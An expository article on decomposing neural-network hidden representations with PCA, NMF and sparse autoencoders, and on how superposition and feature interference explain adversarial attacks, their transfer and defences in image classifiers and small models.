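# Decomposing hidden-layer representations for adversarial attack and defence

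## What it means to decompose a hidden representation, and why the input mapping makes it hard

A deep neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The outputs of an intermediate layer form a vector called the hidden representation of the input. In a large image classifier or language model, this vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. Researchers therefore decompose the vector into a sum of simpler vectors, called components, hoping that each one represents something a person can recognise.

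Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) dates the first description of such inputs to 2014. An altered input affects the output only through the hidden layers, so a good decomposition of those layers lets an analyst identify which components an attack changed, an attacker choose which component to change, and a defender detect the change or remove it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) surveys the early work on the overlap between decomposition and adversarial machine learning.

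### The sum and its parts

Write f for a classifier and x for an input. Cut the network at one hidden layer. The layers up to the cut compute a function g, whose output is the hidden representation h = g(x). The remaining layers compute a second function r, so that f(x) = r(g(x)). A decomposition approximates h by a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ a_1(x) v_1 + a_2(x) v_2 + … + a_k(x) v_k

Each component v_j is a fixed direction in the space of hidden representations. Each coefficient a_j(x) is a number that gives how much of v_j is present for input x. Liu and colleagues write the sum as an exact equality. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the approximate sign. They treat the formula as a hypothesis about a network, called the linear representation hypothesis, in which the coefficients are interpretable properties of the input, such as "is written in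 French".

The sum is convenient because linear operations act on each term separately. Suppose r begins by taking the dot product of h with a weight vector u. The result is roughly the sum of the terms a_j(x) (u · v_j). If u · v_1 = 3, raising a_1 by 1 raises the result by 3, whatever the other coefficients are. This term-by-term calculation works only up to the next non-linear function, and it leaves out any part of h that the components don't capture.

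Liu and colleagues group decompositions by what the components represent. In a dimension-wise interpretation, each component is one coordinate of h or a block of coordinates that jointly encode one meaning. A concept-wise interpretation assigns one component to each concept a researcher has defined, such as a visual concept, a pair of antonyms or a community in a network. In an example-wise interpretation, each component is a prototype that matches a data instance or part of one, such as a region of an image. Liu and colleagues also observed that researchers who used components to direct an attack usually wanted better training data and had little interest in breaking the model for its own sake. For instance, Motoki Sato and colleagues allowed changes to a word's vector only along combinations of other words' vectors, and training on the altered examples improved a text classifier.

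Single coordinates are the easiest components to obtain, but there is no strong reason to expect them to be the right ones. Mikriukov and colleagues recount that early work tried to explain individual units of image networks, and that Been Kim and colleagues soon found general directions to be a better target. Shi and colleagues illustrate why with two features, each stored in its own neuron. If this arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly. The choice of axes therefore changes what a neuron responds to without changing the angles between feature directions.

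### Finding components from data

Often there is no list of concepts, so the components have to come from the activations. One stacks the hidden representations of many inputs as the rows of a matrix A, then looks for a matrix M of components and a matrix W of coefficients whose product WM is close to A. Mikriukov and colleagues describe two standard methods that minimise the error ‖A − WM‖ under different constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from the activations, then finds the directions, at right angles to each other, along which they vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of A, W and M to be zero or more, so components can add to each other but cannot cancel.

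The three hidden vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) have mean (1, 1), and after subtracting it, all the variation lies along the direction (1, −1). PCA reconstructs the vectors exactly from the mean and this one component, which represents a contrast in which more of the first coordinate means less of the second. NMF needs two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coefficients for each vector are its own coordinates. The NMF description is longer but perhaps closer to how a person would describe the data. This fits the comparisons cited in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), in which NMF gave particularly interpretable concepts but reconstructed activations less accurately than PCA. The same paper treats PCA, NMF and several related methods as versions of one problem, dictionary learning. PCA gives dense codes, with most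 coefficients nonzero for every input, while NMF gives moderately sparse ones.

PCA can return no more components than the layer has dimensions. A layer may encode more features than that, an arrangement known as superposition, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves room for them. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In the formulation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adapted to the notation here, the encoder computes the coefficients as a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the representation as ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the components v_j, and there are far more of them than h has entries. A common training objective, which appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*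 (2023), is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is a constant α times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it pushes most coefficients to zero.

That second term also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of an autoencoder with one feature, a true value of 1 and a penalty constant of 1. Training minimises (1 − a)² + a, where a is the autoencoder's output. The minimum is at a = 1/2, so the autoencoder returns half the true value even though it could reconstruct it perfectly. Coefficients from such an SAE therefore tend to be too small, which matters when using them to measure how far an attack moved a component.

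The components a method finds may also not be the network's own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method that only minimises reconstruction error can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. An attack could in principle raise one of these features alone, and a decomposition that had merged them into a single component would have no good way to represent the result. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish claims of different strengths about a feature. The claim that some decoder can read the feature's value from h is fairly weak. It is a separate claim that a method has recovered the feature's true direction, and another that changing the feature alters the model's behaviour by the supposed route. Good scores on common evaluations are weak evidence that the components are real. Shi and colleagues cite a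 result by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial perturbation is a small change d to an input x that makes the model err on x + d. A norm measures the size of d. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. For d = (0.1, −0.1), the L2 norm is about 0.14 and the L-infinity norm is 0.1. An L-infinity limit of ε lets an attacker change every pixel value in an image by up to ε.

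In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class. Liu and colleagues give two ways of posing the targeted problem: find the smallest change that produces the target class, or find the change within a fixed limit that makes the model most confident in that class. The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner is of the former type. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in much of the literature, works within a fixed limit. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An untargeted PGD attack under an L-infinity limit repeats the step

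x_new = Proj( x_old + α · sign(∇J) )

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is here a step size, and Proj moves the result back to the nearest point within ε of the original input. For a targeted attack one measures the loss against the target class and steps the other way.

PGD needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that hiding the weights gives limited protection because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and apply the resulting inputs to the original. These inputs often still work on the original, which is known as transfer.

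Defenders have two main options besides cleaning the input. One is a detector, a second predictor that labels inputs as attacked or clean. Liu and colleagues found that most detectors based on hidden representations used statistics of h without interpreting any part of it, so components were an obvious thing to try. The other is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training set. In its stricter form, an inner step finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues warn that the simpler form tends to overfit to the attack that produced the examples.

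A defence also has to work against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, an attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity they optimise. Mikriukov and colleagues note that many published defences remain vulnerable to such attacks, so success against a fixed, older attack is weak evidence of security.

### From a component back to an input

An attack changes the hidden representation by g(x + d) − g(x), the latent perturbation. In terms of components this is a list of changes to the coefficients, and it is tempting to design an attack the other way round: choose the coefficients to change, then work out d. The trouble is that h is linear in its components while the coefficients are non-linear functions of x. Two hidden units are enough to see the problem. Let

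h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)  and  h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

At x = (1, 0.5) the hidden representation is (1.5, 0.5). Adding d = (0.1, −0.1) gives the input (1.1, 0.4) and the representation (1.5, 0.7), which raises h_2 and leaves h_1 unchanged. At x = (0.5, 1), adding the same d leaves the representation at (1.5, 0), because x_1 − x_2 is −0.5 before the change and −0.3 after it, and ReLU turns both into zero.

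This difference affects how much an attacker must change the input. Suppose the later layers give the wrong class whenever h_2 exceeds 0.6. An attacker starting from (1, 0.5) needs an L-infinity change of just over 0.05, while one starting from (0.5, 1) needs just over 0.55, eleven times as large, to cross the same threshold.

Now describe the layer with the components v_1 = (1, 1) and v_2 = (1, −1). When both units are on, the coefficients a_1 and a_2 are exactly x_1 and x_2, about as clean a decomposition as one could ask for. When the second unit is off, it breaks down:

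| Input x | Change d | h before | h after | (a_1, a_2) before | (a_1, a_2) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.7) | (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.4) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.6, 0.6) | (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.8, 0.8) |

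Raising x_1 by 0.1 changes one component at the first input and both at the second. Near (0.5, 1), no small input change can make the two coefficients differ, because they stay equal while h_2 is zero. The input change needed to alter a given component therefore depends on the starting input, and a change aimed at one component usually alters others too.

Some hidden vectors cannot be produced by any input. No input gives a negative h_1, and even vectors with only positive entries can be unreachable. Suppose we add a third unit, h_3 = ReLU(x_1). When all three units are on, h_3 must equal (h_1 + h_2)/2, so the vector (1.5, 0.7, 1.1) is reachable and (1.5, 0.7, 1) is not. Because the input has only two numbers, the reachable vectors form at most a surface in the three-dimensional hidden space. An attacker who wants to raise h_2 by 0.2 while holding h_1 fixed must also raise h_3 by 0.1.

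How far this restriction extends in real networks depends on what the attacker can control. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies language models under steering, which adds a fixed vector directly to the hidden activations. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the possible prompts form a countable set and produce only isolated points in the hidden space. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about the network, a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the steered activations would then almost surely differ from the prompt's activations at the next position.

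Mishra and colleagues experimented on three small models, of roughly half a billion to one billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. A search procedure tried every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduced the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time, and the nearest available tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt again. However, the search assumed a prompt of the same length, and the theorem concerns exact equality, which is a strict test because almost any displacement will miss a set of isolated points. For attacks, it matters more whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, which they leave to future work.

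With continuous inputs the answer can be the opposite. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied which building blocks can produce every output vector. Ordinary ReLU networks and standard attention layers, which mix information across positions in a sequence, do not do so in general. But most modern transformers use these parts with pre-layer normalisation, which computes x + F(LN(x)), where F is the ReLU network or attention layer and LN rescales the vector to a bounded length. Such a block can produce any output y. Since LN(x) is bounded, so is F(LN(x)), and the map that sends x to y − F(LN(x)) takes a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous map has a fixed point x*, so x* + F(LN(x*)) = y.

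This does not contradict Mishra and colleagues, because Jiang and Haghtalab let the attacker feed arbitrary vectors into the first layer, which a user typing text cannot do. Their theorem also mostly concerns blocks whose input and output have the same dimension. It puts no limit on the distance between x* and the original input, but an adversarial perturbation must be small, so a vector that is reachable in their sense may still be useless to an attacker.

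Even deciding what is reachable can be computationally hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes the output of a two-layer, single-output ReLU network positive. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Deciding whether such a network can reach every output value is equally hard.

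Security researchers had met the same difficulty in software, where the input is a program and the feature vector is a list of its properties. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, analyse it as the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several inputs can share one feature vector, some feature vectors correspond to no input, and trying to change the chosen features also changes others, which they call side-effect features. In preliminary experiments on features of Android programs reported in *PAD* (2023), however, these side effects did not notably reduce the attacks' effectiveness.

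Neural networks are easier to work with than software in one respect, because g is differentiable almost everywhere. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot invert a mapping can still follow its gradient back to the input if the mapping is differentiable. PGD relies on this. An attacker can use the same method to seek a chosen change in a component, but a gradient describes g only near the current input. At (0.5, 1) in the two-unit example, the gradient of h_2 is zero, so an attacker who follows it cannot tell that changing each input by 0.35, to (0.85, 0.65), would raise h_2 to 0.2 and leave h_1 at 1.5.

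## A small network whose best attack can be calculated from its components

In the two-unit example, the same input change moved the hidden layer from one starting point but not from another, because ReLU had switched a unit off. If the mapping g is linear, a given change d shifts the hidden representation by the same amount from every input, and the change that most favours one class over another has an exact formula. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks with a linear g and compared the formula with the attacks PGD found. They then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers, where g is not linear.

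### Superposition and interference

A layer with m dimensions can have only m directions at right angles to each other, so if it encodes more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed it forming in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

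The cost of the extra features is interference. Suppose h is a sum of components a_j v_j, where every v_j has length 1. A later layer that reads feature i by taking a dot product gets

v_i · h = a_i + Σ_(j≠i) a_j (v_i · v_j)

The first term is the true value and the sum is the interference. If v_1 and v_2 are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.5, so activating feature 2 with strength 1 raises the reading of feature 1 by 0.5 even when feature 1 is absent. Interference does little harm on ordinary data as long as few features are active at once, and a ReLU can remove small errors. Stevinson and colleagues include sparsity in their definition of superposition, along with more features than dimensions and at least one pair of overlapping directions.

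An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary data almost never contains. Elhage and colleagues compared the weights from all the inputs to the first output. Without superposition these are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and with it they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Each ε is small, but an attacker can change every input slightly so that the effects add up. With 1,000 other features that each overlap the first by 0.1, the best change of a given length moves the first output √(1 + 1000 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 times as far as it would without the overlaps.

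In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The attacks had an L2 norm of at most a tenth of the average input norm. Gradient descent often failed to find them, because on very sparse inputs the ReLU units were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient, so the researchers calculated the attacks from the weights instead.

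### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues applied this idea to a classification task in which the correct answer is always known. The input has one group of numbers for each of n classes, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Each number is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. With three classes and two numbers per class, the input (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) has sums 0.9, 0.7 and 0, so it belongs to class 1. Because the researchers could recompute the sums after an attack, they could count it as successful only if the prediction changed and the correct class did not. With photographs, one has to assume that a small change doesn't change the correct class.

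The network has two layers and, in the main version, no non-linear function between them:

h = W_e x  and  z = W_d h

The hidden representation h has fewer entries, m, than there are classes, so this layer is called a bottleneck. The vector z holds one score per class, and the highest score gives the prediction. Each column of W_e is the direction that one input entry adds to h. Each row w_c of W_d gives the score for one class, z_c = w_c · h. After training, all the entries in a group had roughly the same direction, and w_c pointed the same way. Each class therefore has a single component, which the encoder adds to h as evidence for that class and the decoder uses to compute the class's score.

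Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class j to class k. The quantity to raise is the margin z_k − z_j, which equals (w_k − w_j) · h. An input change d moves h by W_e d, so it moves the margin by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e d = d · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Write q for the vector W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d · q is at most the length of d times the length of q, and it reaches that value only when d points in the same direction as q. Under an L2 limit of ε, the best change is therefore

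d = ε q / ‖q‖, with q = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

and it raises the margin by ε‖q‖. This is the paper's Proposition 1. In words, the vector w_k − w_j is the direction at the hidden layer that most favours class k over class j, and W_eᵀ converts it into an input change. Each input entry changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and w_k − w_j, so entries that belong to neither class also change if their directions overlap with it.

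This worked example is not in the paper, but it uses the arrangement of two opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found. There are four classes with one input entry each, and their directions in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The decoder uses the same directions to score the classes. The input x = (0.35, 0, 0, 0) gives h = (0.35, 0) and scores of 0.35, 0, −0.35 and 0, so the network correctly predicts class 1. The attacker wants the network to predict class 2 and can change the input by an L2 distance of at most 0.2, with no other restriction on the input.

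Here w_2 − w_1 = (−1, 1), and its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Scaling the vector of these dot products to length 0.2 gives d = (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The attacked input is (0.25, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and its hidden representation is (0.15, 0.2). Class 2 now scores 0.2 and class 1 scores 0.15. The margin has risen by 0.4, from −0.35 to 0.05, so the network predicts class 2 even though the first entry of the input is still the largest.

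If the network had four dimensions and four directions at right angles, the best change would be about (−0.141, 0.141, 0, 0). It would move the margin by only 0.283, less than the 0.35 required, so the attack would fail. The extra movement in the two-dimensional network comes from entries 3 and 4, which carry no evidence for class 1 or class 2. Entry 3's direction is opposite to class 1's, and entry 4's is opposite to class 2's, so raising entry 3 lowers the reading of class 1 and lowering entry 4 raises the reading of class 2.

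Restricting the input affects the attack even in this simple case. If entries cannot go below zero, as in the task, the attacker can't lower entry 4. The best remaining change moves the margin by 0.346 and narrowly fails, but raising the budget to 0.203 would be enough for it to succeed.

Attacks need smaller changes when the directions are more crowded. Suppose only the first entry is active, with value a. Reaching the boundary with another class takes an L2 change of 0.71a when all directions are at right angles and 0.5a in the four-class arrangement. With seven evenly spaced directions in two dimensions, reaching a neighbouring class takes about 0.23a. The formula is a less reliable recipe for reaching a class on the far side of the circle, because it raises one margin while a third class may have the highest score along the way. Stevinson and colleagues note this limit on the proposition.

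### How well the formula matches real attacks

The researchers trained networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes and bottlenecks of 2, 10 and 30 dimensions. For each successful PGD attack, they measured the cosine similarity between the attack's perturbation and the one given by the formula, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The averages were 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, while random directions averaged 0.00. Adding a ReLU and a bias at the output did not change the averages for the two larger networks.

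This agreement is not very surprising, because the gradient of the margin in a linear network points in the formula's direction at every input, and PGD follows gradients. Attacks that never compute a gradient are a harder test. Stevinson and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and observing the output, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the output scores. On the largest network, the average cosine was 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack, compared with 0.97 for PGD in the same test. Both are far above chance for an input with at least 90 entries, so the formula describes a weakness that other methods can also find, though their attacks match its direction less closely.

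Changing the amount of superposition gives stronger evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each tested attack size produced no successful attack. Any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct class. The researchers then kept the bottleneck at 2 or 5 dimensions and added classes. They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, with a budget of 0.2:

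| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-dimensional bottleneck | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5-dimensional bottleneck | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as the number of classes per dimension rises. A wider bottleneck helps at 2, 3 and 4 classes per dimension but not at 1, although Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it helps at any given ratio.

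In a further test, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula requires, because its direction is also at right angles to w_k − w_j.

Compression alone does not determine which inputs an attack changes. The paper illustrates this with two networks that have three classes in two dimensions. In both, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), but v_3 is (1, 1)/√2 in the first network and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w_2 − w_1 is (−1, 1). Its dot product with v_3 is 0 in the first network, so the attack leaves class 3 unchanged, and −√2 in the second, so the attack strongly suppresses class 3. Both hidden layers span the same plane, so knowing only which subspace the layer uses, which is what PCA provides, is not enough to tell the two attacks apart.

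### Correlated data and transfer between networks

The directions a network learns depend partly on which features occur together in its training data. Features that are often active together would interfere often, so training tends to place them where they interfere least. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated condition, all entries were independent. In the paired condition, each entry in one class was active whenever its partner in another class was. In the global condition, the classes formed a circle, and nearby classes tended to be active together.

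They trained ten networks in each condition from different random starting weights. For every pair of networks, they compared the tables of cosines between class directions, which do not change if all the directions rotate together. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables was 0.18 for uncorrelated data, 0.47 for paired data and 0.92 for global data. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlations were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

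Transfer rates between networks followed the same order. In the version of the paper published at the ICML 2026 conference, with seven classes in two dimensions, attacks made on one network succeeded on another 5% of the time for uncorrelated data, 33% for paired data and 98% for global data. The October 2025 draft reported 18%, 32% and 94%.

The formula explains why. If one network's directions are a rotated or reflected copy of another's, all the dot products between them are the same, so W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the same input change for both networks (Proposition 2 in the paper). If the arrangements differ, a change to an unrelated entry that helped the attack on one network may work against it on the other. The rule for the correct class was the same throughout, so all the networks had to compare the same group sums, yet attacks rarely transferred unless the networks had also arranged their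 directions in the same way.

### Image classifiers

In an image classifier, many non-linear layers separate the pixels from the bottleneck, so there is no fixed matrix W_e and no formula for the best change to the pixels. Stevinson and colleagues therefore tested a weaker prediction. They placed a linear bottleneck at the end of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and trained the two together. For an attack from class s to class t, they calculated two numbers for every class c:

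- the latent profile, w_c · (w_t − w_s), which needs only the weights of the last layer
- the input profile, ∇z_c(x) · d, the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels multiplied by the actual perturbation

If attacks exploit interference between the class directions, the two profiles should rise and fall together. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, the perturbation also pushed the score for "ship" up and the score for "horse" down, as the latent profile predicted. The researchers left out the source and target classes, which would agree by construction, and averaged the correlation over successful attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255:

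| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

For STL-10 they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because the dataset has too few labelled images to train a ViT from scratch. The correlation also fell with wider bottlenecks when they repeated the CIFAR experiments with a ResNet-50 and with an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The two-dimensional ViT's attacks might have been unusual because it was a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images against 89% for the ten-dimensional one. The ResNet-50 results make this explanation of the trend less likely, because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between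 94% and 98% while its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

The correlation of 0.89 in the ViT measures much less than the cosine of 0.97 in the small network. In the small network the formula gives the entire perturbation, whereas in the ViT it predicts only how the perturbation affects the scores of the other classes, and even measuring that effect requires gradients through the whole network. Part of the 0.89 may also come from the bottleneck having only two dimensions. If ten class vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, a random hidden direction that favoured the target over the source would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6. With 100 or 200 classes, where the bottleneck has at least 20 dimensions, the match was never better than 0.61.

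The researchers then removed the bottleneck and trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a network use fewer dimensions. They counted how many principal components explained 95% of the variance in the 384-dimensional representation. At a weight decay of 0.1 it took 29 components, and the correlation between the profiles was 0.14. At 0.6 it took 10, with a correlation of 0.40, and at 2.0 it took 6, with a correlation of 0.79. A network can therefore develop the pattern without a built-in bottleneck. But their bottleneck experiments used a weight decay of 0.1, and at that value, interference between class directions explains very little about the attacks on a network without a bottleneck. They suggest that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities, though these correlations show how predictable the attacks became rather than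 how easily they succeeded.

In the small network, features that were often active together were pushed apart, but in the image classifiers similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" ended up close together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found clusters of related meanings when they trained networks to compress word lists from internet text. They argue that the usual picture of interference as something to minimise is incomplete for realistic data. Image classifiers trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes very consistently. However, when Stevinson and colleagues started from a ViT already trained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were almost evenly spaced in a different order each time. They attribute the consistent arrangements to shared confusions between classes,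 which the stronger model no longer had. Shared geometry at the last layer may therefore be a poor explanation for why attacks transfer between strong classifiers.

Earlier layers have no class labels that give the directions, so applying the account to them requires finding components from data. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers passed the activations of a large pre-trained ViT through sparse autoencoders, one layer at a time. On images where the attack had reduced accuracy to zero, this raised accuracy to 1% or 2% at layers 2, 5 and 8 and to 11% at layer 11. At layer 11 it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%. The reconstructions kept most of what made the attacks work, as they must if the autoencoders' components are to explain the attacks, but the experiment did not establish which components interfered.

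### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The small network supports the claim that it is sufficient. Its training labels contain no errors, its best attack can be calculated from its weights, and attacks stop succeeding when every class has its own dimension.

Removing most of the interference between classes left the ViT on CIFAR-10 nearly as easy to attack. Under the same 2/255 attack, its accuracy was 11.5% with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 13.8% with a ten-dimensional one, which had room to keep all ten classes at right angles. The equivalent change had almost eliminated the problem in the small network. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% with the wider bottleneck, and the researchers cite this contrast to show that the vulnerability isn't due to a general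 lack of capacity. The ViT must have had other weaknesses, perhaps including interference in earlier layers. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition could be the main weakness in a tightly compressed model and matter little in another.

### Why adversarial examples exist

The best-known rival account attributes adversarial examples to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label very well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from relying on these patterns.

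They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input, which is closer to a coefficient than to a direction. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is a non-robust feature. For example, a faint texture with strength +0.01 in every picture of one class and −0.01 in every picture of the other would predict the class perfectly, but changing its strength by 0.02 would reverse the prediction.

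Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns of this kind. They took each training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier assign it to another class t, and changed its label to t. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels. When they chose t at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, they chose t by a fixed rule from the original class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new classifier still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

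These results rule out the idea that adversarial perturbations are always meaningless noise, but they do not rule out interference. In the four-class example, the best change to reach class 2 is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) from class 1, (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) from class 3, and about (0, 0.141, 0, −0.141) from class 4. On average, the changes to entries 1 and 3 cancel, while entry 2 rises and entry 4 falls. A new network trained on the perturbed inputs, relabelled as class 2, could therefore learn that a high second entry indicates class 2, which is correct on clean data. Perturbations that exploit interference can carry real information about the target, so relabelling experiments alone may not separate the two accounts.

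The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data and of the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on the network, so the same feature can be robust in a model where its direction is at right angles to the others and fragile in a model where it is not. The four-class example supports Stevinson and colleagues' view, at least for that network, because raising entry 3 increases the score of class 2 relative to class 1 even though entry 3 is not evidence for class 2 in the data.

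Both sides can also explain why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning the same non-robust features. When they trained five architectures on the fixed-rule relabelled images, the architectures that learned more from those images were also more susceptible to attacks transferred from the original model. But learning the same features isn't always enough, since attacks between the argmax networks transferred only 5% of the time when their arrangements differed. Nobody knows how much of the transfer between large image models comes from shared arrangements.

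Some attacks on image classifiers have neither a simple explanation in the data nor a shared geometry. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one model but do not transfer to others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained on relabelled images of this kind, test accuracy was close to guessing, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They call such cases adversarial bugs. To estimate how common these are, they compared the outputs of four other trained copies of the model before and after an attack, and scaled the change so that 1 corresponds to the difference between two clean images from the relevant classes. Small attacks are often specific to one copy of a model. For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a limit of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

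That measure can't settle the dispute over superposition, because it equates transfer with the use of patterns in the data. An attack on interference would count as using a data pattern if the copies had similar arrangements, and as a bug otherwise.

Several researchers take positions in between. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, one should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. At the other end, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, raise the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had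 earlier been more cautious, noting that there were compelling explanations that did not involve superposition. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes and cite Nakkiran's examples.

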